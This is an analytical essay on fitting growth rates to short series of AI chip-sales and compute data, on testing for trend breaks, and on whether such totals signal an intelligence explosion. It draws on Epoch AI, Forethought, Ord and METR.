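Sales, measured in H100 equivalents, doubled in the half-year to the first quarter of 2025 and grew 1.4-fold in the next half-year. The number of chips sold, excluding the H20 (the weakened chip for China), rose by only 7% in the first of those periods, from about 791,000 to 850,000. Almost all the growth came from replacing Hoppers with Blackwells, each of which counts as about 2.5 H100s.

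That source of growth had largely run out by mid-2025. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Nvidia then replaced its first main Blackwell chip, the B200, with the B300, which made up two-thirds of Blackwell sales by the autumn. The B300 has more memory, but in the January table it counts for the same number of H100-equivalents as the B200, so the switch added nothing to the total.

Splitting sales by generation, or counting chips as well as computing power, would show this pattern. Comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier also helps. In the table, quarter-on-quarter growth ranges from 1.12-fold to 1.49-fold, equivalent to 1.6-fold to 4.9-fold a year, while year-on-year growth stays between 2.75-fold and 2.97-fold for the last four quarters. But a year covers only about half of a chip generation, since Hopper launched in late 2022 and Blackwell in late 2024.

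The next such change had begun by autumn 2026. Nvidia had started to ship its Rubin chips, but Epoch AI noted that the company had not recorded any revenue from them by the end of its fiscal quarter in July. Quarterly additions will probably jump when those sales appear. Both the lull before the sales and the jump after them would be weak evidence of a lasting change in growth. Changes at one company can also affect the world total. Bogaart and colleagues attribute part of the growth in quarterly additions to Broadcom's TPU shipments, which doubled in one quarter.

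### Factors that multiply

Many of these totals are products of several factors, and modest growth in each factor can give fast growth in the product. The amount of computing that companies get from their chips, for instance, depends on how much they spend, on price-performance (the computing power that a dollar buys) and on utilisation. If spending grows 1.5-fold a year, price-performance 1.4-fold and utilisation 1.2-fold, the product grows

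1.5 × 1.4 × 1.2 = 2.52-fold a year.

After three years, computing has grown sixteenfold but spending only 3.4-fold. On a logarithmic chart, the slopes of the factors add up, so multiplication, unlike mixing, makes a line steeper without bending it.

The line bends when one of the factors reaches a limit. If utilisation starts at 50% and grows 1.2-fold a year, it reaches 86% after three years and would have to exceed 100% in the fourth. Once utilisation stops rising, the product grows 2.1-fold a year at most, and its doubling time lengthens from nine months to about eleven. This slowdown can happen without any change in demand or investors' confidence.

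*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, for example, reports that the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year, so total performance grew about 2.5-fold a year. The computing used to train the largest models grew faster, at about 4.2-fold a year. This is because the fastest company-owned supercomputers tripled their speed each year, partly by using less precise arithmetic, and the largest training runs became 1.4 times as long each year (3 × 1.4 = 4.2).

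Training runs cannot keep getting 1.4 times as long every year. At that rate, a three-month run would become a 16-month run after five years, and by then much better chips would be available. When runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute will slow from 4.2-fold to threefold a year, even if companies keep building supercomputers at the same pace.

Changing the unit can also add a second source of growth to a total. Li's figure of 4.6-fold growth in agentic inference capacity, for instance, combines 2.6-fold growth in arithmetic speed with a roughly 1.8-fold rise in agentic work per unit of speed. Quoting 4.6-fold as growth in "AI compute" would count an improvement in chip design as part of the build-out.

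An analyst can expose this effect only by splitting the total into factors that multiply together, rather than parts that add up, and plotting each factor separately. This is hardest for token totals. Google's 6.7-fold growth in a year could come from 1.5 times as many users, each making 1.5 times as many requests, with three times as many tokens per request. It could also come from the same users making the same requests with 6.7 times as many tokens each. The first would be strong evidence of rising demand, while the second might reflect little more than a change of model. Google does not publish the figures needed to tell which happened.

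## How growth rates are fitted to short series

An analyst has to turn a dozen or so uneven numbers into one growth rate, and the method can affect the result as much as the data. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. In October, Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* gave a rate of 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI put growth in 2023, which only the first estimate covers, at roughly sixfold.

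Over three years, the January rate, a doubling every seven months, multiplies quarterly sales by 36, while the October rate, a doubling every nine months, multiplies them by 16. Most of the slowdown was already visible in January's data. The estimate changed mainly because Epoch AI stopped using one rate for the whole period.

### Fitting a line to logarithms

Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so the usual method is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the data. This is a log-linear regression. If yₜ is the amount sold in quarter t, the model is

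ln yₜ = a + bt + eₜ,

where a sets the level, b is the growth rate per quarter and eₜ is the error, the gap between the data and the line. Least squares picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The yearly growth factor is then e^(4b), because a year has four quarters.

The table shows the results of applying the method to the sums of all entries in Epoch AI's January table, from the last quarter of 2022, when Google's chips first appear, to the third quarter of 2025.

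| Quarter | Sold (thousand H100-equivalents) | Fitted line | Data relative to the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 91 | 117 | −22% |
| Q1 2023 | 117 | 165 | −29% |
| Q2 2023 | 245 | 232 | +5% |
| Q3 2023 | 394 | 328 | +20% |
| Q4 2023 | 534 | 463 | +15% |
| Q1 2024 | 925 | 653 | +42% |
| Q2 2024 | 1,119 | 921 | +22% |
| Q3 2024 | 1,361 | 1,299 | +5% |
| Q4 2024 | 1,903 | 1,833 | +4% |
| Q1 2025 | 2,718 | 2,585 | +5% |
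| Q2 2025 | 3,047 | 3,647 | −16% |
| Q3 2025 | 3,892 | 5,146 | −24% |

The slope b is 0.344 per quarter, which gives growth of e^(4 × 0.344), or about 4.0-fold a year. Epoch AI's rate was lower, at 3.3-fold, possibly because its fit included the last quarter of 2025, for which the table had only partial figures. Adding that quarter to the twelve above lowers the result to 3.2-fold. A single quarter can change the result this much because least squares weights each quarter by its distance from the middle of the period, so the first and last quarters affect the slope most.

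A confidence interval shows how precisely the data determine the slope. The calculation starts from the typical size of the errors, s, where s² is the sum of the squared errors divided by n − 2, and n is the number of quarters. The standard error of the slope is

SE = s ÷ √Σ(t − t̄)²,

where t̄ is the middle of the period. The slope is more precise when the data lie close to the line and when they cover a long time. For twelve quarters, a 90% interval extends 1.81 standard errors on either side of the slope. Here s is 0.227 and the standard error is 0.019, so the interval for yearly growth runs from 3.5-fold to 4.5-fold. If the errors meet the assumptions behind the formula, intervals calculated in this way will contain the true growth rate 90% of the time.

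Epoch AI calculated its own interval from the standard error of the slope and got 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold a year, or doubling times of six to eight months. The October rate of 2.5-fold lies outside that range. The two rates cover different periods, so the January interval isn't necessarily wrong, but the gap shows how little we can learn about the current rate from an interval around a past average. Even at the bottom of the January range, sales would grow about 20-fold over three years, compared with 16-fold at the October rate.

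### Why the interval is too narrow

The formula for the standard error assumes that each quarter's error is independent, so a point above the line doesn't make the next more likely to be above it. But in the table, the first two quarters are below the line, the next eight are above it, and the last two are below it. The correlation between one quarter's error and the next is about 0.54.

If neighbouring errors have a correlation of ρ, n quarters contain roughly as much information as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones, which is fewer than four for the twelve quarters here. The standard error should be about √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), or 1.8, times as large, which widens the interval to between 3.1-fold and 5.1-fold. If the errors in Epoch AI's fit were equally correlated, its range of 2.7 to 4.1 would widen to roughly 2.3 to 4.8 and include the October rate. These corrections are approximate, because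 twelve points are also too few to estimate ρ well.

Some of the correlation arises because Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales in each calendar quarter by blending two fiscal quarters in proportions of one to two. If the fiscal quarters had independent errors of equal size, the errors in neighbouring calendar quarters would have a correlation of 0.4, because each calendar quarter shares a fiscal quarter with the next. Averaging would also make the errors about 25% smaller, so the blended data would look more precise than the original data without containing any more information.

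Huawei's entries come from annual totals, so they add no random scatter within a year, no matter how uncertain those totals are.

An error that grows steadily is worse, because it doesn't add to the scatter around the fitted line. Suppose the assumed chip prices were right at the start but drifted enough over three years to make the final estimate of computing power 20% too high. The fitted annual growth factor would be about 6% too high, for instance 3.5 instead of 3.3, yet the confidence interval would be just as narrow. An analyst can allow for this by recalculating the series many times with different plausible price histories and fitting a line to each version. The spread of the slopes would then include the uncertainty in the prices.

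The correlation in the table has a more basic cause than any of these, which is that a straight line was fitted to data that curve. When points lie below a line at both ends and above it in the middle, growth was faster than the line at first and slower later. Widening the interval allows for the poor fit, but a better model would have more than one growth rate.

### Testing for a break

A structural break is a date at which the level or growth rate of a series changes. The simplest test, known as a Chow test, compares one line for the whole period with separate lines before and after a chosen date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, since they have four adjustable numbers instead of two. The test therefore measures whether the errors shrink by more than the extra flexibility would explain:

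F = [(S₁ − S₂) ÷ 2] ÷ [S₂ ÷ (n − 4)],

where S₁ is the sum of squared errors with one line and S₂ is the sum with two. With twelve quarters, if growth never changed and the errors are independent, F exceeds 4.5 only 5% of the time.

Here are the results for four possible break dates in the January data.

| Last quarter before the break | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Sum of squared errors |
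|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 4.0-fold throughout | – | 0.514 |
| Q3 2023 | 7.8-fold | 3.0-fold | 0.104 |
| Q4 2023 | 6.7-fold | 2.7-fold | 0.078 |
| Q1 2024 | 6.7-fold | 2.8-fold | 0.076 |
| Q2 2024 | 5.9-fold | 2.8-fold | 0.119 |

Adding a break at the end of 2023 removes 85% of the squared error and gives an F-statistic of 22. The long runs of points on one side of the line also disappear. Fitting two lines in January would have given growth of about 2.7-fold a year since the start of 2024, close to the figure Epoch AI published nine months later. That rate also matches Epoch AI's separate estimate of growth in new capacity from 2024 to 2025.

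The break at the end of 2023 coincides with a change in coverage, because the entries for AMD, Huawei and Amazon begin in the next quarter. Epoch AI expected the missing makers to have little effect on its growth rate because they accounted for less than 10% of chip production at that time, but they make up 25% of the total in its own table for the first quarter that includes them. Repeating the test with only Nvidia and Google gives growth of 6.7-fold a year before the break and 2.9-fold after it, with an F of 15, so the slowdown in these data is real and does not depend on the change in coverage.

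The test gives too many false alarms when analysts choose the break date after looking at the chart. If at least three quarters must lie on each side, a series of twelve quarters has seven possible break dates, and an analyst who picks the date where the line seems to bend has in effect tested all seven. A single test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time, while seven independent tests would give at least one 30% of the time. These seven tests overlap, so the true figure is lower than 30%, but it is still well above 5%.

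One remedy is to fix the date in advance from outside knowledge, such as the launch of a product. Another is to search for the date openly and demand stronger evidence. Dividing the 5% significance level by the number of dates tested raises the threshold for F from 4.5 to 9.8. More exact methods calculate how large the biggest F across all the dates would be by chance. The break in chip sales passes this stricter test easily. The table also shows that growth after the break stays between 2.7-fold and 3.0-fold when the break is moved by a quarter or two, which is a further reason for confidence. Growth before the break is much less certain, because the estimate depends on four to seven quarters during a surge.

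It is harder to tell whether the 2.5-fold rate marks a return to normal. An older Epoch AI estimate has the total computing power of Nvidia's chips growing 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Hopper chips already made up 77% of that total, so the period includes much of the 2023 surge, and growth before the surge was probably slower than 2.3-fold. On that evidence, quarterly additions are still growing faster than the total did before ChatGPT, though this compares a flow with a stock.

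Epoch AI found that signs of a further slowdown since 2024 were statistically insignificant, but this is weak evidence of steady growth because a short series can reveal only a large change. Suppose an analyst has ten quarters of data from the start of 2024, with errors as large as those in the January table for that period, and compares the first five quarters with the last five. The difference would be significant at the 5% level only if the yearly growth factor had fallen by about a quarter, for instance from 2.9-fold to 2.2-fold. If the errors were correlated, the fall would have to be even larger. A slowdown large enough to upset investors' plans could therefore go unconfirmed for a year or more. The lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips makes a slowdown even harder to identify, since the lull itself would look like the start of one.

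When a series has several breaks, its average growth rate may not match the growth in any actual period. For example, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard reports that the computing power a dollar buys has grown 49% a year since 2023, but it was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell. A forecast of 49% for the next year would probably be too high between chip generations and too low during a change of generation.

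### A series of a few months

Estimates of much steeper growth come from much shorter series. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson analysed how much OpenAI's researchers use AI agents that write and run code, valuing that use at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. He estimated that spending had recently been doubling about once a month, using what he calls breakpoint fits, which allow the growth rate to change at one or more dates.

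The data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on AI's role in the company's own research. At the start of 2026 the median researcher made only modest use of agents. By mid-August the median researcher was spending more than $600 a day, and the top tenth of users more than $7,000. According to the blogger Willison's (2026) description of OpenAI's chart, the median researcher's spending was near zero through February, about $50 a day by April and $150 by June. It stayed at about $150 to $165 into July, then climbed steeply to about $600 in late August.

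The doubling time in those readings depends heavily on the interval. Spending doubled about every five and a half weeks between April and June, barely grew for several weeks, then doubled about every three weeks from mid-July to late August. A monthly doubling time fairly summarizes the rise from spring to late summer, but spending never grew at that rate for long.

Willison guesses that the July acceleration began when employees gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, much of the rise was a response to one event and would level off once researchers had adapted to the new model. Because the figures value use at list prices, they could also have risen when employees switched to a more expensive model, even if they processed the same number of tokens. OpenAI says its figures cover most but not all use because the tools change quickly, so part of the growth could come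 from better coverage.

Daily figures add less information over monthly ones than their number suggests. The same researchers use much the same tools on Tuesday as on Monday, so errors on successive days are highly correlated. A chart with more than a hundred daily points may contain only a handful of separate developments, and fitting a model with a break requires estimating a level, two growth rates and the date of the break from them.

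Monthly doubling cannot continue for long. From $600 a day, it would take the median researcher past the $7,000 a day of today's heaviest users in less than four months, and to about $2.5 million a day after a year. The series is still valuable evidence that OpenAI's researchers changed how they worked during 2026, but it is nearly useless for forecasting how much they will spend in 2027.

A series of records also has few data points, even when it covers several years, because it changes only when a record is broken. Epoch AI's seven-month doubling time for the largest AI data centre, for example, depends on a few construction projects. The record was 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, 100,000 in September, 200,000 in February 2025 and 300,000 that June. If the record kept doubling every seven months, it would rise from 1.5 million in November 2026 to 6 million by January 2028. Epoch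 AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by then. Unless another site is larger, the record's doubling time over that period will be almost eleven months.

### Exponentials and S-curves

All of these rates must eventually fall, because chips, electricity and researchers' budgets are finite. The standard model of growth towards a limit is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts out almost exponential and flattens as it approaches a ceiling L. A quantity x on this curve grows at the rate

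k(1 − x/L),

where k is the growth rate when x is very small. At 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by 1%. At 10% of the ceiling it has fallen by only a tenth, and at half the ceiling it has fallen by half. Most of the slowdown therefore comes late, after several more doublings.

Suppose a quantity follows a logistic curve, initially growing 2.5-fold a year, and now stands at 100, a tenth of its ceiling of 1,000. An analyst with data for the past three years who fits an exponential through the first and last points gets growth of 2.42-fold a year.

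| Year | Logistic curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| −2 | 17.5 | 17.1 |
| −1 | 42.6 | 41.3 |
| 0 (now) | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 217 | 242 |
| 2 | 410 | 585 |
| 3 | 635 | 1,416 |

The two curves differ by at most about 3% over the years with data, far less than the uncertainty in Epoch AI's chip estimates, so no statistical test could tell them apart. Three years after the data end, the exponential is more than twice as high as the other curve and has passed the ceiling.

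Fitting a logistic curve instead doesn't solve the problem, because early data barely constrain the ceiling. If the growth rate is r₁ when the quantity is x₁, and r₂ when it is x₂, solving the two growth equations for L gives

L = (r₁x₂ − r₂x₁) ÷ (r₁ − r₂).

The denominator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so small errors in them produce large errors in the estimated ceiling, L. In the example, the rate is 0.907 when the quantity is 10 and 0.825 when it is 100. If the first rate is estimated 0.03 too high and the second 0.03 too low, the estimated ceiling is about 600. If the errors are reversed, it is about 3,500. If the reversed errors are 0.05 instead, the growth rate appears to rise and the formula gives no ceiling.

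Real growth rates are less certain than this. For chip sales from early 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, the 90% interval is about 0.1 on either side of the estimate, even before allowing for correlated errors. A ceiling fitted to such data would be almost useless as evidence that the boom was nearly over or that it had years to run.

Evidence about a limit on growth is much more useful than a fit to the curve. For example, Epoch AI argues on economic grounds that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. Runs have been getting 1.4 times as long each year, so it expects them to reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. This forecast uses data on past runs only for the growth rate and bases the limit on reasoning about costs, which people can examine and dispute before growth slows.

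### How OpenAI's 2018 estimate fared

The best-known fitted growth rate in AI comes from OpenAI, which estimated in 2018 that the computing used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. That rate did not last. It would have increased training compute about 2.4-million-fold in the six years after 2020, but Epoch AI's dashboard puts the actual growth for leading language models since 2020 at about 10,000-fold.

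The 2018 figure may have been fair for the small group of exceptional systems and the period of about five years that it described. A longer series gives a much lower rate. In 2024, Epoch AI studied models that were among the ten largest by training compute at release. Their training compute grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 4.9 to 5.7. Epoch AI also found that growth at the frontier had slowed to match the trend for AI models in general.

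The same study compared a simple exponential with three alternatives: a faster growth rate after some date, a break in the trend, and hyperbolic growth. None was robustly better than the simple exponential, but Epoch AI could not rule out an acceleration. Even fourteen years of data were consistent with more than one account of the trend. Studies that look for breaks in measures of AI capability have the same problem, usually with fewer years of data.

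As of November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is 4-fold to 6-fold a year, which compounds to between 64-fold and 216-fold over three years. The central estimate is close to the earlier study's 5.3-fold, although the two studies cover different periods and choose their models differently. That agreement is better evidence of a stable trend than either study's interval. If training runs stop getting longer, growth would fall to about 3.6-fold a year unless developers add chips faster.

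## The argument that the totals signal a threshold in capability

Training compute has grown at a fairly steady rate for years, so anyone who expects a capability threshold has to explain why steady growth in an input would sharply change what AI can do. There are two main arguments. One, the crossing argument, is that AI will soon do more research than people, and that research as a whole will then speed up. The other, the feedback argument, is that better AI speeds up the work of improving AI. In both, computing capacity matters mainly because it supports AI research.

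### How sharp a change has to be

A discontinuity is a jump far larger than the past trend would give in the same time. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of past technologies, measures each jump as the number of years of past progress achieved at once. In its worked example, a quantity that has grown by 2 units a year stands at 600, and five years later it reaches 800. The 200 extra units are worth 100 years of past progress. Only five years went by, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For a quantity that grows g-fold a year and rises from y₁ to y₂ in d years, the same calculation is

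discontinuity = ln(y₂ ÷ y₁) ÷ ln g − d years.

The researchers examined 38 trends and called a discontinuity large if it was worth at least 100 years of progress. Twelve trends (32%) had at least one large discontinuity that clearly broke from an established pattern, and ten events caused all of these discontinuities. Nuclear weapons, for example, represented about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive. Because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, 32% is a loose upper bound for technology in general. The two AI trends they studied, in image recognition up to 2012 and in chess from 1984 to 2018, had no discontinuity of even ten years.

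The size of a discontinuity depends on the trend it is measured against. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* leaves the choice of trend to researchers' judgement. The *Great Eastern*, a Victorian steamship, was for example about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

The size of the jump in AI chip sales also depends on the trend used for comparison. Nvidia's quarterly sales rose from 77,000 to 571,000 H100-equivalents between the last quarter of 2022 and the first quarter of 2024. That put sales 11 years ahead of the trend during 2022, when they grew about 1.18-fold a year, but little more than one year ahead of a trend based on the 2.3-fold yearly growth in the total computing power of Nvidia's chips since 2019. The 11-year figure is weak evidence of a historic break because it relies on a trend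 of only a few quarters.

Fast-growing quantities also rarely show discontinuities by this measure. A total that triples every year would have to jump to 59,000 times its trend value to get even ten years ahead. AI could therefore cross an important threshold without a jump that AI Impacts would count. A lasting change in the growth rate may matter more. After the invention of the printing press, for instance, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43.

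### The crossing argument

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the crossing argument in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They measure AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. Human research effort grows about 4% a year. They estimate that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, because inference compute grows 2.5-fold and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls tenfold.

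Suppose AI starts with 0.16 units of effort and people with 100.

| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.16 | 100.2 | – |
| 1 | 104 | 4 | 108 | 1.08-fold |
| 2 | 108 | 100 | 208 | 1.9-fold |
| 3 | 112 | 2,500 | 2,612 | 12.6-fold |
| 4 | 117 | 62,500 | 62,617 | 24-fold |

AI adds little to total research effort in the first year, but by the third it does almost all the research. Total effort accelerates only because AI's share of it grows. The consequences would still be enormous if technological progress depends on total effort.

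The tenfold fall in cost is the less well supported of the two growth figures. MacAskill and Moorhouse base it mainly on prices, which also fall when companies compete harder. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites a conservative estimate that more efficient algorithms alone cut the computing needed to run a model threefold a year. At that rate, AI effort would grow 7.5-fold a year instead of 25-fold. It would take 28 months instead of 17 to grow from 1% of human effort to parity, so the argument does not depend much on the exact rate.

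More effort does not produce proportionally more progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this with a standard model from growth economics,

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β),

where A is the level of technology, L is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is positive when new ideas become harder to find as technology advances. If effort grows steadily, technology eventually grows at λ/β times the growth rate of effort.

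In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case, AI effort grows fivefold a year for a decade after it matches human effort. Measured as continuous growth rates, that is about 41 times as fast as 4% a year, so technology would eventually advance about 41 times as fast too. They calculate that the decade would bring more than three hundred years of progress at current rates. The average speedup over the decade is less than 41-fold, presumably because progress takes time to reach its new speed.

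The argument holds only if AI systems can do almost all the intellectual work of research, because a million copies of a model that chooses research questions badly may choose them no better than one copy. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably reach this level within two decades, but growth in the number of copies does not show that it will.

It also depends on the premise that AI effort can replace human effort, rather than only add to the parts of a project that AI can do. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their present speed, projects would finish at most ten times as fast, even if AI did the rest instantly. Adding AI researchers would then have little effect until AI could do the remaining tenth.

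### The feedback argument

The crossing argument treats AI's growth rate as given, whereas the feedback argument tries to explain how it could change. The usual model is

dA/dt = kA^r,

where A is now a measure of AI capability, k is a constant, and r determines how strongly present capability speeds up further improvement. Dividing both sides by A gives the relative growth rate, kA^(r−1). If r is 1, this rate is constant and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the rate rises as A grows, and growth is hyperbolic. If r is below 1, A keeps growing but falls further and further behind an exponential trend.

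Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | First four doublings, in months | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | Ever slower percentage growth |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Exponential |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 | Formula reaches infinity after 93 months |
| 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | Formula reaches infinity after 24 months |

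Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how the economists' model leads to this equation. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the computing capacity devoted to research. If AI does all the research, the effort L equals C × A. Substituting this into the model gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

With C held constant, this is the feedback equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, which means that doubling research effort eventually more than doubles efficiency. For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and progress speeds up without any additional chips.

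If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, r is 0.5 and the loop cannot sustain exponential growth on its own, but it can if computing capacity also grows exponentially. The growth rate of efficiency then settles at λ/(β − λ) times that of computing capacity, so in this example the two grow equally fast. The totals therefore matter much more when r is below 1 than when it is above 1.

Nobody knows whether r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, is above or below 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates that generally put it above 1, but they put the chance of an accelerating loop at only about even. A short series of measurements would not settle the question, because ordinary noise could hide the difference. If the first doubling of efficiency took 12 months, the second would take 12.9 months with an r of 0.9 and 11.2 months with an r of 1.1.

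### Which growth laws reach infinity

No one needs to believe that capability will literally become infinite to use a hyperbolic model. It could describe growth well over many doublings before some limit takes effect. But Ord shows that a rising growth rate does not imply hyperbolic growth. For a general law dA/dt = f(A), the time needed to reach infinity from a starting level A₀ is

t* = ∫ dA ÷ f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

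If this integral is finite, A reaches infinity at a finite date. The integral is finite for f(A) = A^1.001 but infinite for f(A) = A × log A. In the second case A grows doubly exponentially, so its growth rate rises forever, but A stays finite at every date. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number, because they learned a little from one another.

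Ord's more important point is that feedback takes time. A model has to be designed, trained and put to work before it can help to build the next one. Ord calls the time for one trip around this loop the generation time. If every generation takes a year, capability changes in steps, and the feedback law dA/dt = A² becomes

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + Aₙ².

Starting at 1, the continuous version reaches infinity after one year. The stepwise version reaches 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in successive years, but it never reaches infinity, because only finitely many generations fit into any period.

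Capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if generation times shrink quickly enough for their infinite sum to be finite. If the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into four years. Any minimum generation time, however short, rules this out.

Such a limit seems almost certain. Ord notes that changing the software around a model can take seconds, improving its initial training takes months, and replacing today's most advanced method of printing chips could take decades. Ord therefore thinks a plausible path begins with exponential growth at the pace of human research, accelerates as AI shortens each generation, settles into a faster exponential, and then levels off.

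Ord's results also make it harder to test for runaway growth. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proposes estimating the exponent from records of power, data and benchmark scores. It argues that an exponent that stays above 1 implies infinite growth at a finite date, while physical ceilings such as a fixed power supply can rule this out. But an exponent measured over a limited range may not hold beyond it. Ord therefore treats a high value as some evidence of an explosion, but well short of confirmation.

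The choice of scale also matters, because the same exponential progress gives an r of 1 if A is measured directly and 0 if its logarithm is used. Some measures could reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. For example, a system's average time between mistakes becomes infinite when it stops making mistakes on a particular set of tasks, but it can still be poor at others.

### From compute to capability

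Connecting these arguments to the totals requires an assumption about how much progress comes from added computing capacity. Genewein and colleagues use "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were additional chips. They multiply 1.5-fold yearly growth in the computing power a dollar buys, 2.5-fold growth in spending and threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency, and get about 11-fold growth a year. The same chip totals are consistent with ability rising in a straight line, if each equal step requires ten times as much effective compute as the last, or exponentially, if ability is proportional to effective compute.

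Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a study of international agreements to pause AI, uses a more detailed model. Capability F runs from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. It grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^½,

where K is a developer's computing capacity, x is the share devoted to research and φ(F) is the productivity of research, which rises with capability. Because of the square root, a developer needs four times as much computing to double the pace of research.

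In Gan's main case, computing capacity doubles every six months, and φ rises tenfold between F = 0 and F = 1. The transition takes 18 months, and capability moves through the second half of the scale in the last three months. Solving the equation with each source of acceleration switched off gives the following times.

| | Computing doubles every six months | Computing stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
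| Better models speed up research | 18 months | 32 months |
| Research productivity stays fixed | 30 months | 81 months |

Growth in computing and feedback from better models contribute about equally here, and either one alone cuts the time by more than half. Gan assumes that computing quadruples each year. If it tripled instead, as the world's stock did in 2025, the transition would take about 20 months rather than 18. The numbers are only illustrative, since Gan took the 18 months from a published scenario and assumed the square root and the tenfold rise. But they show how a model in which computing plays a large role can still predict a fast transition after the chip total stops growing.

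### What the arguments imply for the totals

Neither argument requires the growth of the totals to accelerate at first.

| Case | What accelerates | Chips and electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing | Total research effort | Can keep growing at their present rate |
| Software feedback, r above 1 | Software efficiency | Can stay flat |
| Software feedback, r below 1 | Nothing, unless computing growth speeds up | Must keep growing to sustain exponential progress |
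| AI also speeds up chip-making and construction | Software first, then hardware | Accelerate after a delay |

In the crossing argument, AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, and chips contribute a factor of 2.5, or 28% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If inference compute stopped growing but efficiency kept improving at the same rate, AI effort would still grow tenfold a year. It would then take 24 months instead of 17 to go from 1% of human effort to parity.

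A software-driven acceleration could therefore leave the chip and energy totals growing along their earlier trends for years. Even if much better AI made computing far more valuable, companies would still wait a long time for electrical transformers and gas turbines. Orders and prices would probably respond before capacity did. Token totals could rise sooner, but a switch to models that write more would also raise them.

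MacAskill and Moorhouse expect physical totals to accelerate eventually. They describe an "industrial explosion" in which AI-controlled robots build factories, power plants and more robots, and output doubles every few years or even every few months. The change would then show clearly in chip and electricity totals, but only after AI and robots could do most of the work people do now.

The steep rise in the totals since 2023 is therefore weak evidence of a threshold. It shows that developers have more of an input that both arguments depend on, which brings them closer to the threshold if AI's quality is high enough. But neither argument predicts these particular growth rates, and an investment boom could produce the same ones. Evidence about the pace of AI research is more informative.

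### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most detailed evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal test results, training compute, staffing data and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

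One of METR's calculations uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. Globaia, a website that tracks AI trends, reports that the scores of Anthropic's models rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was more cautious overall and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

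The estimate depends heavily on the method. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the tests, and 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The 1.4 figure could be more accurate if Anthropic's models were behind the best in 2025 and have since caught up, or it could be too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these tests.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Globaia reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated from this estimate that AI's contribution was about 1.7-fold. If the overall speed-up were only 1.4-fold, the same calculation would give about 1.3-fold.

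People were still closely involved in the work. Anthropic rated how much AI contributed to 378 kinds of task involved in building its models. By August 2026, according to Globaia, Claude led 26% of the work, with a person approving the result, and none was fully automated. If those shares reflect researchers' time, cutting the time spent on Claude-led work to zero would speed up the whole process only 1.35-fold. A 1.7-fold speed-up would also require large time savings in work where people and AI collaborate.

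Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The tests also favour tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have accelerated less.

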